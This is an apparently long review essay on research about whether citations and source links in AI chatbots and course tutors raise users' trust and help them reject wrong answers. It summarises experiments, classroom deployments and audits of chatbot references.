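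In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to look up information and make plans with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built into a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, which won't reveal an error in the source itself.

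Most of the increase in trust therefore seems to come from the presence of a link, not from what people find when they open it.

### Facts and opinions

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had people choose the more trustworthy of two answers, then showed them explanations to see whether they changed their minds. Source attribution raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation tested, but only on factual or technical questions. Participants mostly ignored it on subjective questions.

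*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) found that citations had no significant effect on trust when chatbots discussed political topics such as abortion and gun laws. The 66 liberals and conservatives in the analysis rated screenshots of chatbots with different political leanings. Their trust depended far more on whether an answer fitted their beliefs. Answers that confirmed their beliefs scored about half a point higher on a 7-point scale for trust in the chatbot's competence than answers that challenged them. However, the study had too few participants to detect an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

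Political opinions may explain why Li and Aral found that references had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration or taxes. But this doesn't explain why references raised trust on police oversight, or why they had no significant effect on the much more factual question of how often adults need vaccines. If Łajewska and Balog are right, citations should affect trust more in tutoring than in political debate, because most coursework questions have factual or technical answers, such as dates, that students have no political reason to dispute.

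### Readers who do respond to the quality of citations

Websites where people compare AI answers provide another kind of evidence. Visitors see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and researchers then work out which features the winning answers share. The results are correlations, and they measure preference rather than trust, but they can draw on a very large number of comparisons.

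*Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with this preference nearly as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), where zero would mean no association. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect, although one would expect them to make users like the answer less if users had been reading the sources.

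*SciArena* (2025) ran similar comparisons with researchers, using questions about scientific literature, and found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons by 102 researchers. An answer's chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points when it had one standard deviation more citations than the other answer, and rose by 1.8 points when its sources were more varied. In a much smaller set of comparisons by PhD holders and PhD students, answers were less likely to be preferred when their numbered citations did not match the reference list.

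Researchers may know the cited papers or care more about proper citation. They also had to judge the answers, which ordinary users don't have to do. A student new to a subject is probably more like an ordinary user than a researcher, but nobody has run the same comparison with students.

Making the evidence easier to see may help people who aren't experts. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked to the steps and results of a data analysis, shown in a floating window. In one online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. Designers of AI tutors should hope for this pattern, which is a counterexample to the idea that citations make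 everything more believable. These citations may have worked differently because the window showed the calculation behind the claim, whereas readers who follow a link to a long article have to find the relevant sentence themselves.

### Source icons on a screenshot

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and the largest of the three experiments. The eight interviewees were aged 16 to 29, and three were under 18, so the interviews may reflect students' views better than the other evidence here does. Interviewees called sources "proof". A 17-year-old said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", but had also followed AI-provided links to fake or non-existent websites. One interviewee wanted at least ten good sources, while another said one was enough if it was credible.

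They also admitted that they might not check the sources. One said that she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush, because checking was extra work. Several preferred excerpts from the source to bare links, since an excerpt would show exactly where a claim came from.

In the survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 81% recalled receiving inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. Almost everyone said they verified answers sometimes, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. Only 14 people said they always verified. These self-reported habits are slightly at odds with Ding's experiment, where hovering was rare, though people who say "sometimes" may well mean one answer in ten.

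Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about gardening, medicine or mathematics and was either right or wrong. Some people saw source icons below the answer, some saw source icons along with confident or doubtful wording, and others saw a confidence label or percentage. A control group saw the answer alone.

The mathematics item, which would suit a school physics course, was to find the acceleration of a 2 kg block on a frictionless surface under a force of 4 newtons. The right answer is force divided by mass, or 2 meters per second squared. The wrong answer states that acceleration equals mass times force and gives 8. By that rule, a heavier block would speed up faster under the same force, so a student could catch the error by thinking for a moment or checking a page on Newton's second law.

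Across the three topics, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (an average of 3.63 versus 3.78 on a 5-point scale). Both averages fall between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and the wrong medical answer recommended up to 7,400 mg of a blood-pressure drug daily, about three times the highest dose in the right answer.

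People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw no indicator. They also gave it the highest average score for perceived accuracy (3.79), but none of the differences between conditions was significant. The study therefore did not find the boost that Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral reported. This may be because an effect of the size Li and Aral found would be hard to detect here, and because a picture of an icon gives people less to respond to than a working link.

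Warren and colleagues do not report whether source icons affected ratings of right and wrong answers differently, which is the comparison that would matter most for tutoring. They do report a related comparison for indicators of high or low confidence, which they assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. One version combined confident or doubtful wording with sources. None of these indicators made people significantly better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. People rated answers with high-confidence indicators 3.77 for accuracy and those with low-confidence ones 3.62. Right and wrong answers received the same two ratings in that analysis, so the indicators affected ratings as much as correctness did.

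Participants then learned whether the answer had been right and rated the chatbot again. In these second ratings, the differences between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen some expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

Once people know that an answer is wrong, a citation gives them no further information about whether to trust it, so this result doesn't show that the influence of citations is temporary. Nobody tells the history student that the answer she received is wrong. Her situation resembles the first set of ratings, and she may remember the wrong date for years before anyone corrects her.

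### From one answer to a whole term

A student who uses a tutor for twelve weeks may read hundreds of answers. Participants in these experiments read one, nine or ten in a single sitting. They also had little reason to care whether the answers were true. Ding and colleagues paid $2 and Li and Aral paid $2.40, regardless of how well participants judged the answers. A student with a grade at stake might check more, though a deadline might make her check less.

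Over a term, the errors a student discovers would probably affect trust more than links do. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning of a single error lowered trust by far more than any indicator had raised it. Students can discover errors when they get marked work back, compare answers with classmates or hear a teacher contradict the tutor. After finding several, a student may stop giving the tutor's citations much weight. But if a false answer with a convincing link never comes up in an exam or an essay, the student may count it as another correct answer.

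Students could also come to check links more or less often over time. In Li and Aral's experiment, the extra attention that references attracted faded within a few answers. Ding and colleagues expected hovering to decline over ten questions, but it didn't. Both studies took most people less than twenty minutes, so neither is much of a guide to behavior in the tenth week of a course. A student might open some links, find that they are reliable and sensibly open fewer. She might equally stop because nothing bad has happened yet, without having learned how reliable they are.

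Trust ratings taken at the start and end of a term would not distinguish these two students or show whether either had become a better judge. Neither Ding nor Li and Aral measured this, since they did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, and Warren and colleagues recorded no decisions. Researchers could learn more by giving links to a random half of a class and comparing everyone's trust in right and wrong answers in the first week and the last. Ratings would still not show what students do with an answer, which Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) and others have tested more directly.

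## Experiments on whether sources help people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded both how people rated answers and which right and wrong answers they adopted. Neither of the two studies was limited to students, but the second is the best available evidence on whether links help people reject wrong answers.

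### Sixteen people thinking aloud

In June 2024, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. Each question had a definite answer, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants accepted 33 of the 34 right answers, but also 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were slightly more confident in those nine wrong answers than in the right ones (6.15 versus 5.97 on a 7-point scale).

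Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. In 4 other cases they checked sources and kept the wrong answer. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. A page about Go is likely to give the board's size, but the article on the Great Reform Act does not give Grampound's date.

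These numbers are too small to show how much checking helps. People also behave differently with a researcher listening. Participants opened sources in about 64% of cases in this study and 26% in the online experiment that followed.

### Eight questions, with and without links

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions online, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system presented as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity so that they could control whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three clickable links came with it. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. The researchers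 preregistered the experiment, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting data, which gave them less freedom to pick out flattering results.

They measured reliance by whether a person's final answer matched Theta's. Discrimination is again agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
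|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative figures mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs. The Grampound question is another example. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence of what explanations and links do than the low scores themselves.

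When Theta gave only an answer, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.2. This 16.2-point improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was statistically significant. Explanations, by contrast, made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

AI tutors nearly always explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In that comparison, links improved discrimination by 7.6 points, about half as much. People accepted wrong answers 5.9 points less often and right answers 1.7 points more often. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so this comparison alone can't rule out that links make no difference.

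However, the researchers also tested whether the effect of links on discrimination depended on whether there was an explanation, and this three-way interaction was not significant. The difference between 16.2 and 7.6 may therefore be due to chance, and their average, about 12 points with a margin of error of about ±7, may be a better estimate for both kinds of response. But the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of this size. Explanations could plausibly weaken the effect of links, because a reader satisfied by the explanation has less reason to open a link. People clicked a little less when there was an explanation, though this difference was not quite significant.

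### How much difference this would make with a better tutor

Real tutors are right far more than half the time. Suppose a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and students respond to it as these participants responded to Theta. With explanations alone, they would accept about 70 of the 90 right answers and 8.3 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations and links, they would accept about 72 of the right answers and 7.7 of the wrong ones. Adding links would therefore lead to about two more good decisions per hundred questions, mostly because students would accept more right answers. The gain is probably worth having, given how little effort a link takes, but students would still accept more than three-quarters of the tutor's errors.

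Dropping explanations would probably be a mistake, even though links without explanations gave the best discrimination in the table. At the rates in the table, once a tutor is right more than about 75% of the time, people make more good decisions with explanations alone than with links alone, because they accept more of the right answers. Students also usually need to understand the answer, not just know it.

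Even in the condition with links and no explanation, participants answered only about 53% of these questions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### More confident in wrong answers too

Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on the 7-point scale. Some of this increase may have been justified, since accuracy on those questions rose from 22% to 32%. But even with links, 68% of answers were wrong.

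Confidence rose more when Theta was right, from 4.55 to 5.50. Without links or explanations, people were more confident when Theta was wrong than when it was right. With links, they were about equally confident in both cases. This was an improvement, even though links raised confidence in wrong answers too. Looking only at confidence in wrong answers would have suggested that links were harmful, while looking only at which answers people gave would have missed the rise in confidence.

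Links also made a bare wrong answer seem better justified. People rated its justification 3.90 out of 7 with links and 2.81 without, although most never opened a link.

Participants could write a follow-up question to Theta or say that they were satisfied. When Theta had given an explanation, links cut the share who wanted to ask more from 28% to 13% if its answer was right, but only from 28% to 26% if it was wrong. This result is more encouraging for tutoring, because students who respond like this would ask fewer unnecessary questions and still be almost as likely to question a wrong answer.

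### The people who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. Those 45 people account for more than half of the cases in which anyone opened a link. The figures below combine responses with and without explanations.

| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
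|---|---|---|---|
| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% | +18.7 points |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% | −1.0 point |
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% | −7.8 points |

Accuracy on wrong answers was 37.0% when participants opened a link and 24.2% when they did not, but opening the link may not have caused this 13-point difference. The researchers randomly assigned the links but let participants decide whether to click them. The people who clicked may have been more careful or better informed, and might have done better even without links. They may also have clicked when an answer already looked suspicious. If people instead clicked most on questions they found hard, the comparison would understate the benefit.

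The overall effect is also a little too large to explain easily by people opening links. Links raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about 8 points across all participants, but people opened them in only a quarter of those cases. If links helped only when opened, they must have raised accuracy in that quarter by about 32 points. People who opened links got 37% right, so they would have got only about 5% right without them, which is hard to believe on a question with two options. Either links also helped some people who didn't open them, or chance exaggerated the effect. Chance seems more likely to me, because people who ignored the links spent hardly any longer on a question than people who had none.

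People who opened a link under a wrong answer still got the question wrong 63% of the time. The quality of the sources does not obviously explain this, since Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. But a person might open only one of the three pages, skim it and miss the relevant fact. The researchers had also obtained the links by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, which may have turned up pages that addressed the right answer less directly.

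Source links are more likely to help when the sources are this good. A real, accurate page about South America's population lets a careful reader work out that Brazil does not have two-thirds of it. Many of the pages cited in the audits described earlier would not have let a reader catch an error this way. The researchers warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

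An explanation that contradicts itself can also make people more wary of a wrong answer. Three of the twelve wrong explanations did this. One said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so something else about those questions could explain the gap. Still, when a tutor shows its figures, students can check them without leaving the page.

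### Putting the evidence on the screen

Since most people leave links closed, some researchers have shown them the evidence directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were hard because other people had written them to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and a third instead saw an explanation that ChatGPT had generated from the same paragraphs.

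| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

The group given paragraphs and the group given explanations were about equally accurate overall (73% and 74%), but reading the paragraphs took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanations. The group given paragraphs was somewhat less likely to be misled when ChatGPT was wrong.

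A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and an explanation that cited them, which is close to what a course tutor with good citations offers. They relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw only the explanation, but they were no more accurate overall than people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used an old model that was right on 78% of the claims.

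The 54% in the table is only slightly better than guessing, which is discouraging for tutors that search before answering. ChatGPT had read the same paragraphs as the people and still got these claims wrong. For about one claim in five, the search had not found all the necessary evidence. When a tutor reads its sources well, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that the sources do not make obvious. Students who check those sources may be misled by the same passages or miss the same evidence.

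### Search results beside genuine and false answers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) decided for participants whether they would check the AI's answers. They had 560 American adults rate the accuracy of nine AI-written answers on a 5-point scale. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three contained a major one. One group saw only the answers. A second group saw each answer beside a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question. A third group had to search for themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found.

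| Group | Genuine answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Searched for themselves | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of hallucinated answers but not of genuine ones. The rating gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people saw results, and to 0.74 when they ran the search themselves. Designers would hope for this effect from citations. But the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the middle of the scale, so many people presumably still thought those answers were mostly right.

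Only the people who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher than the control group did. The increase was small, and Nahar and colleagues say the reason for it is unclear, but they suggest that people may distrust an AI system that appears to confirm its own answers.

Unlike most tutors' citations, the search results in the experiment came from searching for the question, so a wrong answer could not skew the search, as it can when a tutor looks for sources after writing its answer. About 91% of the results included at least one correct answer, so people who read them usually had the information they needed to catch an error. A student can get much the same benefit by typing her original question into a search engine instead of following the tutor's link.

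Both groups with search results became better at spotting the language model's errors, and they rated it lower overall than the control group did (about 3.3 versus 3.55). Learner A's trust would fall in the same way if their judgment improved.

### Citations that mark the error

The strongest results come from citations that make it almost explicit that the answer is wrong. In the second experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of which were wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One of the wrong statements was that visits from the United States outnumbered those from Colombia by more than 2,000 to 1, when the true ratio was 1,844 to 1.

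| Shown beside each statement | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| A citation showing the steps and results | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without supporting information, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones, but with citations they rated the correct ones almost five points higher on a six-point range.

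However, the citation panel was already open and highlighted the discrepancy in red, so people did not have to decide to check, find the relevant passage or notice the conflict. This is closer to reading a teacher's corrections than to following a link. The researchers could mark every error because they had planted the errors themselves. A real AI tutor would have to find its own errors, and in Zyskind's tests, models that compared claims with cited papers caught most of the wrong claims but not all. A student who got used to seeing errors marked in red might assume that an unmarked error had been checked and was correct.

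The results for code are probably a better guide to how ordinary links work, because people had the evidence but had to work to interpret it. Over half of the 30 people who saw the code were beginners at programming or had no experience. Code raised ratings of correct statements nearly as much as citations did, but left people undecided about the wrong ones. One participant thought that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs" and seemed accurate, although four of the ten statements were false.

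As with the search results, better judgment did not bring more trust in the system. People who saw citations rated the chatbot less reliable overall than people who saw code did (0.77 versus 1.80). In the paper's first experiment, where every statement was correct, citations had raised perceived reliability from 1.10 to 2.60. The difference suggests that people responded to the citations' content as well as their presence. Both experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether anyone would have made better decisions.

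### Physicians who read the sources

Reading a source does not always protect people, even experts, from accepting wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin diseases and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

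Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. Some of it may have come from physicians thinking again. The more informative cases are the ones where CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
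|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians' reading of the passages helped somewhat. In these disagreements, they saw support for CORA's answer in 71% of the cases where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. But once physicians saw support, they were nearly as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

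The right-hand column is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. A physician who already had doubts might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change the answer. The direction of cause is therefore uncertain, though the difference between 8% and 65% is large.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation that is on topic but does not establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation. The history student could make the same mistake by taking a sentence about dozens of abolished boroughs as confirmation of her tutor's date. The physicians were reading about their own specialty, most had at least four years' experience after their training, and CORA had highlighted the relevant sentences. A first-year student reading a long article would probably find it harder to notice what is missing.

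### Why links can raise trust and still reduce errors

These experiments differed from the earlier ones in what they measured, whether the sources could reveal an error, and whether people saw the sources' content, which may be why the results seem to conflict. In the earlier experiments, links raised trust slightly, and Li and Aral found that broken or irrelevant links removed at most about half of that gain.

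| Experiment | What it measured | Could the sources expose an error? | Who saw what they said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trust ratings | Unknown, since nobody checked | Probably very few |
| Li and Aral | Trust ratings | Rarely tested | Few |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers and confidence | Usually | Those who clicked, in about a quarter of cases |
| Nahar and colleagues | Accuracy ratings | Usually | Everyone with search results |
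| *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* | Accuracy ratings | Yes, with the error marked | Everyone with citations |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answers | Often not clearly | Everyone |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. In Kim's experiment, links raised people's confidence but also made them less likely to adopt wrong answers, so both findings can be true of the same people. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nahar's participants also gave ratings, and their ratings of false answers went down. Unlike Kim's participants, they had the search results in front of them, and those results usually contained the right answer.

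In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the research and separate skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so skepticism and verification had to be inferred. They argue that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

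A source link makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make the answer feel as though it needs no checking. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, nobody could open the source icons. Yet the group that saw icons with confident or doubtful wording gave the highest average rating for having enough information to judge the answer's accuracy. This is weak evidence, because only one of the other indicators had a significantly lower rating, but it fits the idea that people can feel able to check an answer when they are not.

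The overall effect of a link on a wrong answer then depends on how many people open it and what they find:

change in acceptance = (share who leave it closed × rise in their acceptance) − (share who open it × fall in theirs)

The effect of a source link can depend on the linked page, even when the same number of students open it. Suppose a quarter of students open the link in the Grampound example, and seeing the link makes the other three-quarters 4 percentage points more likely to accept the wrong date. If the linked page clearly gives the date as 1821, acceptance among those who open it might fall by 40 points, so overall acceptance would fall by 7 points (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 40 = −7). If the page is the article on the Great Reform Act, acceptance among those who open it might fall by only 4 points, so overall acceptance would rise by 2 points (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2).

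These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why there is no single answer to whether links work. Designers may be able to improve the result by getting more students to read the source or by choosing sources that address the exact claim. Getting students to read an article that never mentions Grampound would achieve little. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots, concludes that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

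None of these experiments directly compared a page that exposes an error with one that is only on the same topic. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would make this comparison. With students and questions from their own course, it would show whether students can recognize when a page on the right topic doesn't answer their question.

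## Whether students open the sources: evidence from courses and observed use

Students can't use even an excellent source to correct a mistake if they never open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one link in about a quarter of cases, but they were adults answering eight questions in one online session. Students with a project due may behave differently. Few people who run AI tutors in real courses have published records of which sources students open. More often, they count the questions students ask and survey students about whether the tutor was helpful.

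### One click for every ten questions

*Disdoc* (Doney, 2025) gives the most detailed record. It describes a tutor of the same name that Doney built for Computer Systems, an advanced programming course at Virginia Tech. Of the 340 students enrolled, 227 took part over two weeks in spring 2024, while building a web server and preparing for the final exam. They asked 1,099 questions on the chat platform Discord, where classmates could also read the replies.

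For each question, Disdoc posted the four most relevant passages from the course materials. Each passage came with its document's name, a link to the document and a preview, such as a code snippet or a page image with the passage highlighted. Students could also ask for an answer that GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, and they did so for 97% of questions. The links appeared alongside this answer but were not attached to specific sentences in it.

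Students clicked 112 times on 4,396 links, a rate of about 2.5%. Only 56 of the 227 participants, about a quarter, ever clicked one, although the thesis gives the share as 33%.

The 2.5% figure understates students' interest in sources, since nobody has to open all four links to check an answer. The four passages also came from only two or three documents on average. Students clicked about once for every ten questions, which is still well below the rate in Kim's experiment.

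In the earlier invented example, acceptance of the wrong date fell by 7 points when a quarter of students opened a page that clearly corrected it. If only a tenth opened it, acceptance would fall by just 0.4 points on the same assumptions (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4), so even a clear correction would have almost no effect on average.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, however. Students could read Disdoc's previews without clicking, and Discord does not record what people read, so more of them may have compared the answer with its sources. Some clicks also had little to do with checking. The three students who clicked most mainly opened past final exams, probably to study from them. Half of the ten most frequent clickers opened the project's FAQ page, which many students don't know exists. For these students, the links were useful for finding course materials.

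Doney also offered extra credit for up to five reviews of Disdoc's posts. About 37% of participants left exactly five, so some may have asked questions mainly to have something to review. A student who doesn't need the answer has little reason to open its source, so the click rate might have been higher without the extra credit.

### Courses that surveyed students about their tutors

*Alan* (Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto, whose answers contained clickable citations and ended with a list of sources. In *Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations*, Han and Emara (2026) put an assistant inside the online textbook, with links to the sections it had used. Neither paper reports how often students clicked the links.

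Two other courses offer evidence about trust. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that ran for 14 weeks in a South Korean graduate course on AI programming. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes NeuroBot TA, which used textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines to answer medical students' questions about neuroscience and neurology.

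| Tutor | Students in the course or study | Students who used it | Sources shown to students | Survey replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disdoc | 340 | 227 took part | Four passages with previews and links | 33, of which 20 were complete |
| Alan | 453 | 251 registered | Clickable citations and a source list | 40 |
| Toronto textbook assistant | Not reported | Not reported | Links to textbook sections | Number not reported |
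| South Korean tutor | 477 | 235 | None described | Mandatory, three rounds |
| NeuroBot TA | 190 | Not given separately | Not described by Dartmouth | 143 |

Users sent Alan 2,217 queries between late January and April 2025. In the survey after the final exam, one student enjoyed getting sources, "especially timestamps to lecture recordings". Another was sure that Alan had the most accurate definitions of the concepts in the course. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that transparency and a close match with the course fostered trust.

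This may be right, but the 40 replies came from only 16% of registered students, and those who liked Alan were probably more likely to reply. About 100 students had asked only a few questions, while about ten had asked 50 or more each. If some of the occasional users stopped because they distrusted the answers, the survey could easily have missed them. No group used Alan without citations, so the comments can't separate the effect of the citations from that of a tutor with good information about the course.

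A teaching assistant graded the textbook assistant's answers and found that 93% were accurate and that the references were correct in 89% of cases. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 4% of them were accurate but had a wrong reference. A student who opened one of those references might doubt a correct answer. Still, these are good results, and 89% of surveyed students found the assistant helpful.

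When the assistant is inside the textbook, its sources are also about as easy to open as they can be. If students still rarely opened them, the effort of clicking would be a less convincing explanation for low click rates elsewhere. Han and Emara could test this by logging clicks.

### Trust without visible links

In the South Korean course, the tutor retrieved five passages for each answer and passed them to the model. Kweon and colleagues do not mention showing these passages to students in their description of the tutor. Students rated the tutor's trustworthiness at 3.27 out of 5 before they used it, 3.44 partway through the course and 3.51 at the end. They rated human instructors at 4.38.

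Trust therefore rose by about a quarter of a point over the term, apparently without help from links. Students gave the first rating before they had tried the tool, so the rise may only mean that it was better than they expected. Nobody compared the ratings with the accuracy of the answers, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. A course that did show links could see the same rise for the same reason, and without a comparison group, its designers might credit the links.

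Students with no coding experience used the tutor 62 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for advanced programmers. A few very heavy users may account for much of this gap, since six students produced 30% of all exchanges. This is still a concern because the students who relied most on the tutor included those least able to spot its mistakes.

Dartmouth reports that students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot's curated knowledge more than general chatbots. It describes no comparison group, such as students using the same tutor without curated sources. The claim seems to rest on students' own comparisons with chatbots they had used elsewhere. Dartmouth's closest figure is that more than a quarter of the 143 survey respondents highlighted the tutor's trustworthiness and reliability, along with its convenience and speed. That falls well short of "overwhelmingly", although students can trust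 a tutor without mentioning it in a survey.

Thomas Thesen, who led the study, says that students appreciated knowing that answers came from their course materials rather than from the whole internet. This kind of trust comes from knowing how the system works in general, so a student can have it without opening a source. It is reasonable if the tutor's answers reflect its sources accurately. But students mainly used NeuroBot to check facts, especially before exams, and a student who is using the tutor to check her notes may not think to check the tutor as well.

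### Nine chatbots and twelve undergraduates

Students also use general chatbots, which usually cite the web. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) tested nine of them in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek. They asked each one 30 questions about science, geography, literature, politics and sports, and the 270 answers contained 1,517 references.

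All nine chatbots put references in the text of the answer. Six could also show them in a sidebar, five at the bottom of the answer and two at the top. Eight displayed web links, and seven showed a preview when users hovered over a reference. A student who switches between chatbots therefore has to learn where each one puts its sources and how much it shows before she clicks.

The number of references also depended heavily on the chatbot. Claude always gave ten, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed limit in the software. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references, Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 4.0, and DeepSeek averaged 2.1. If a chatbot always gives ten references, a student can't use the number to judge how much evidence supports the answer.

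One of the two researchers scored the quality of each reference with the CRAAP test, a checklist that librarians teach to students, and the other reviewed the scores. The test rates a source from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it is, for a maximum of 20. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, each averaging 15.48, and Hunyuan scored lowest, averaging 11.65. References that did not exist got the minimum score for accuracy and relevance.

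Reputable sources were not always useful. References from Alibaba's Qwen had the second-highest score for authority (3.22) but the lowest for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). A student who judged them by the name of the website would have overrated them.

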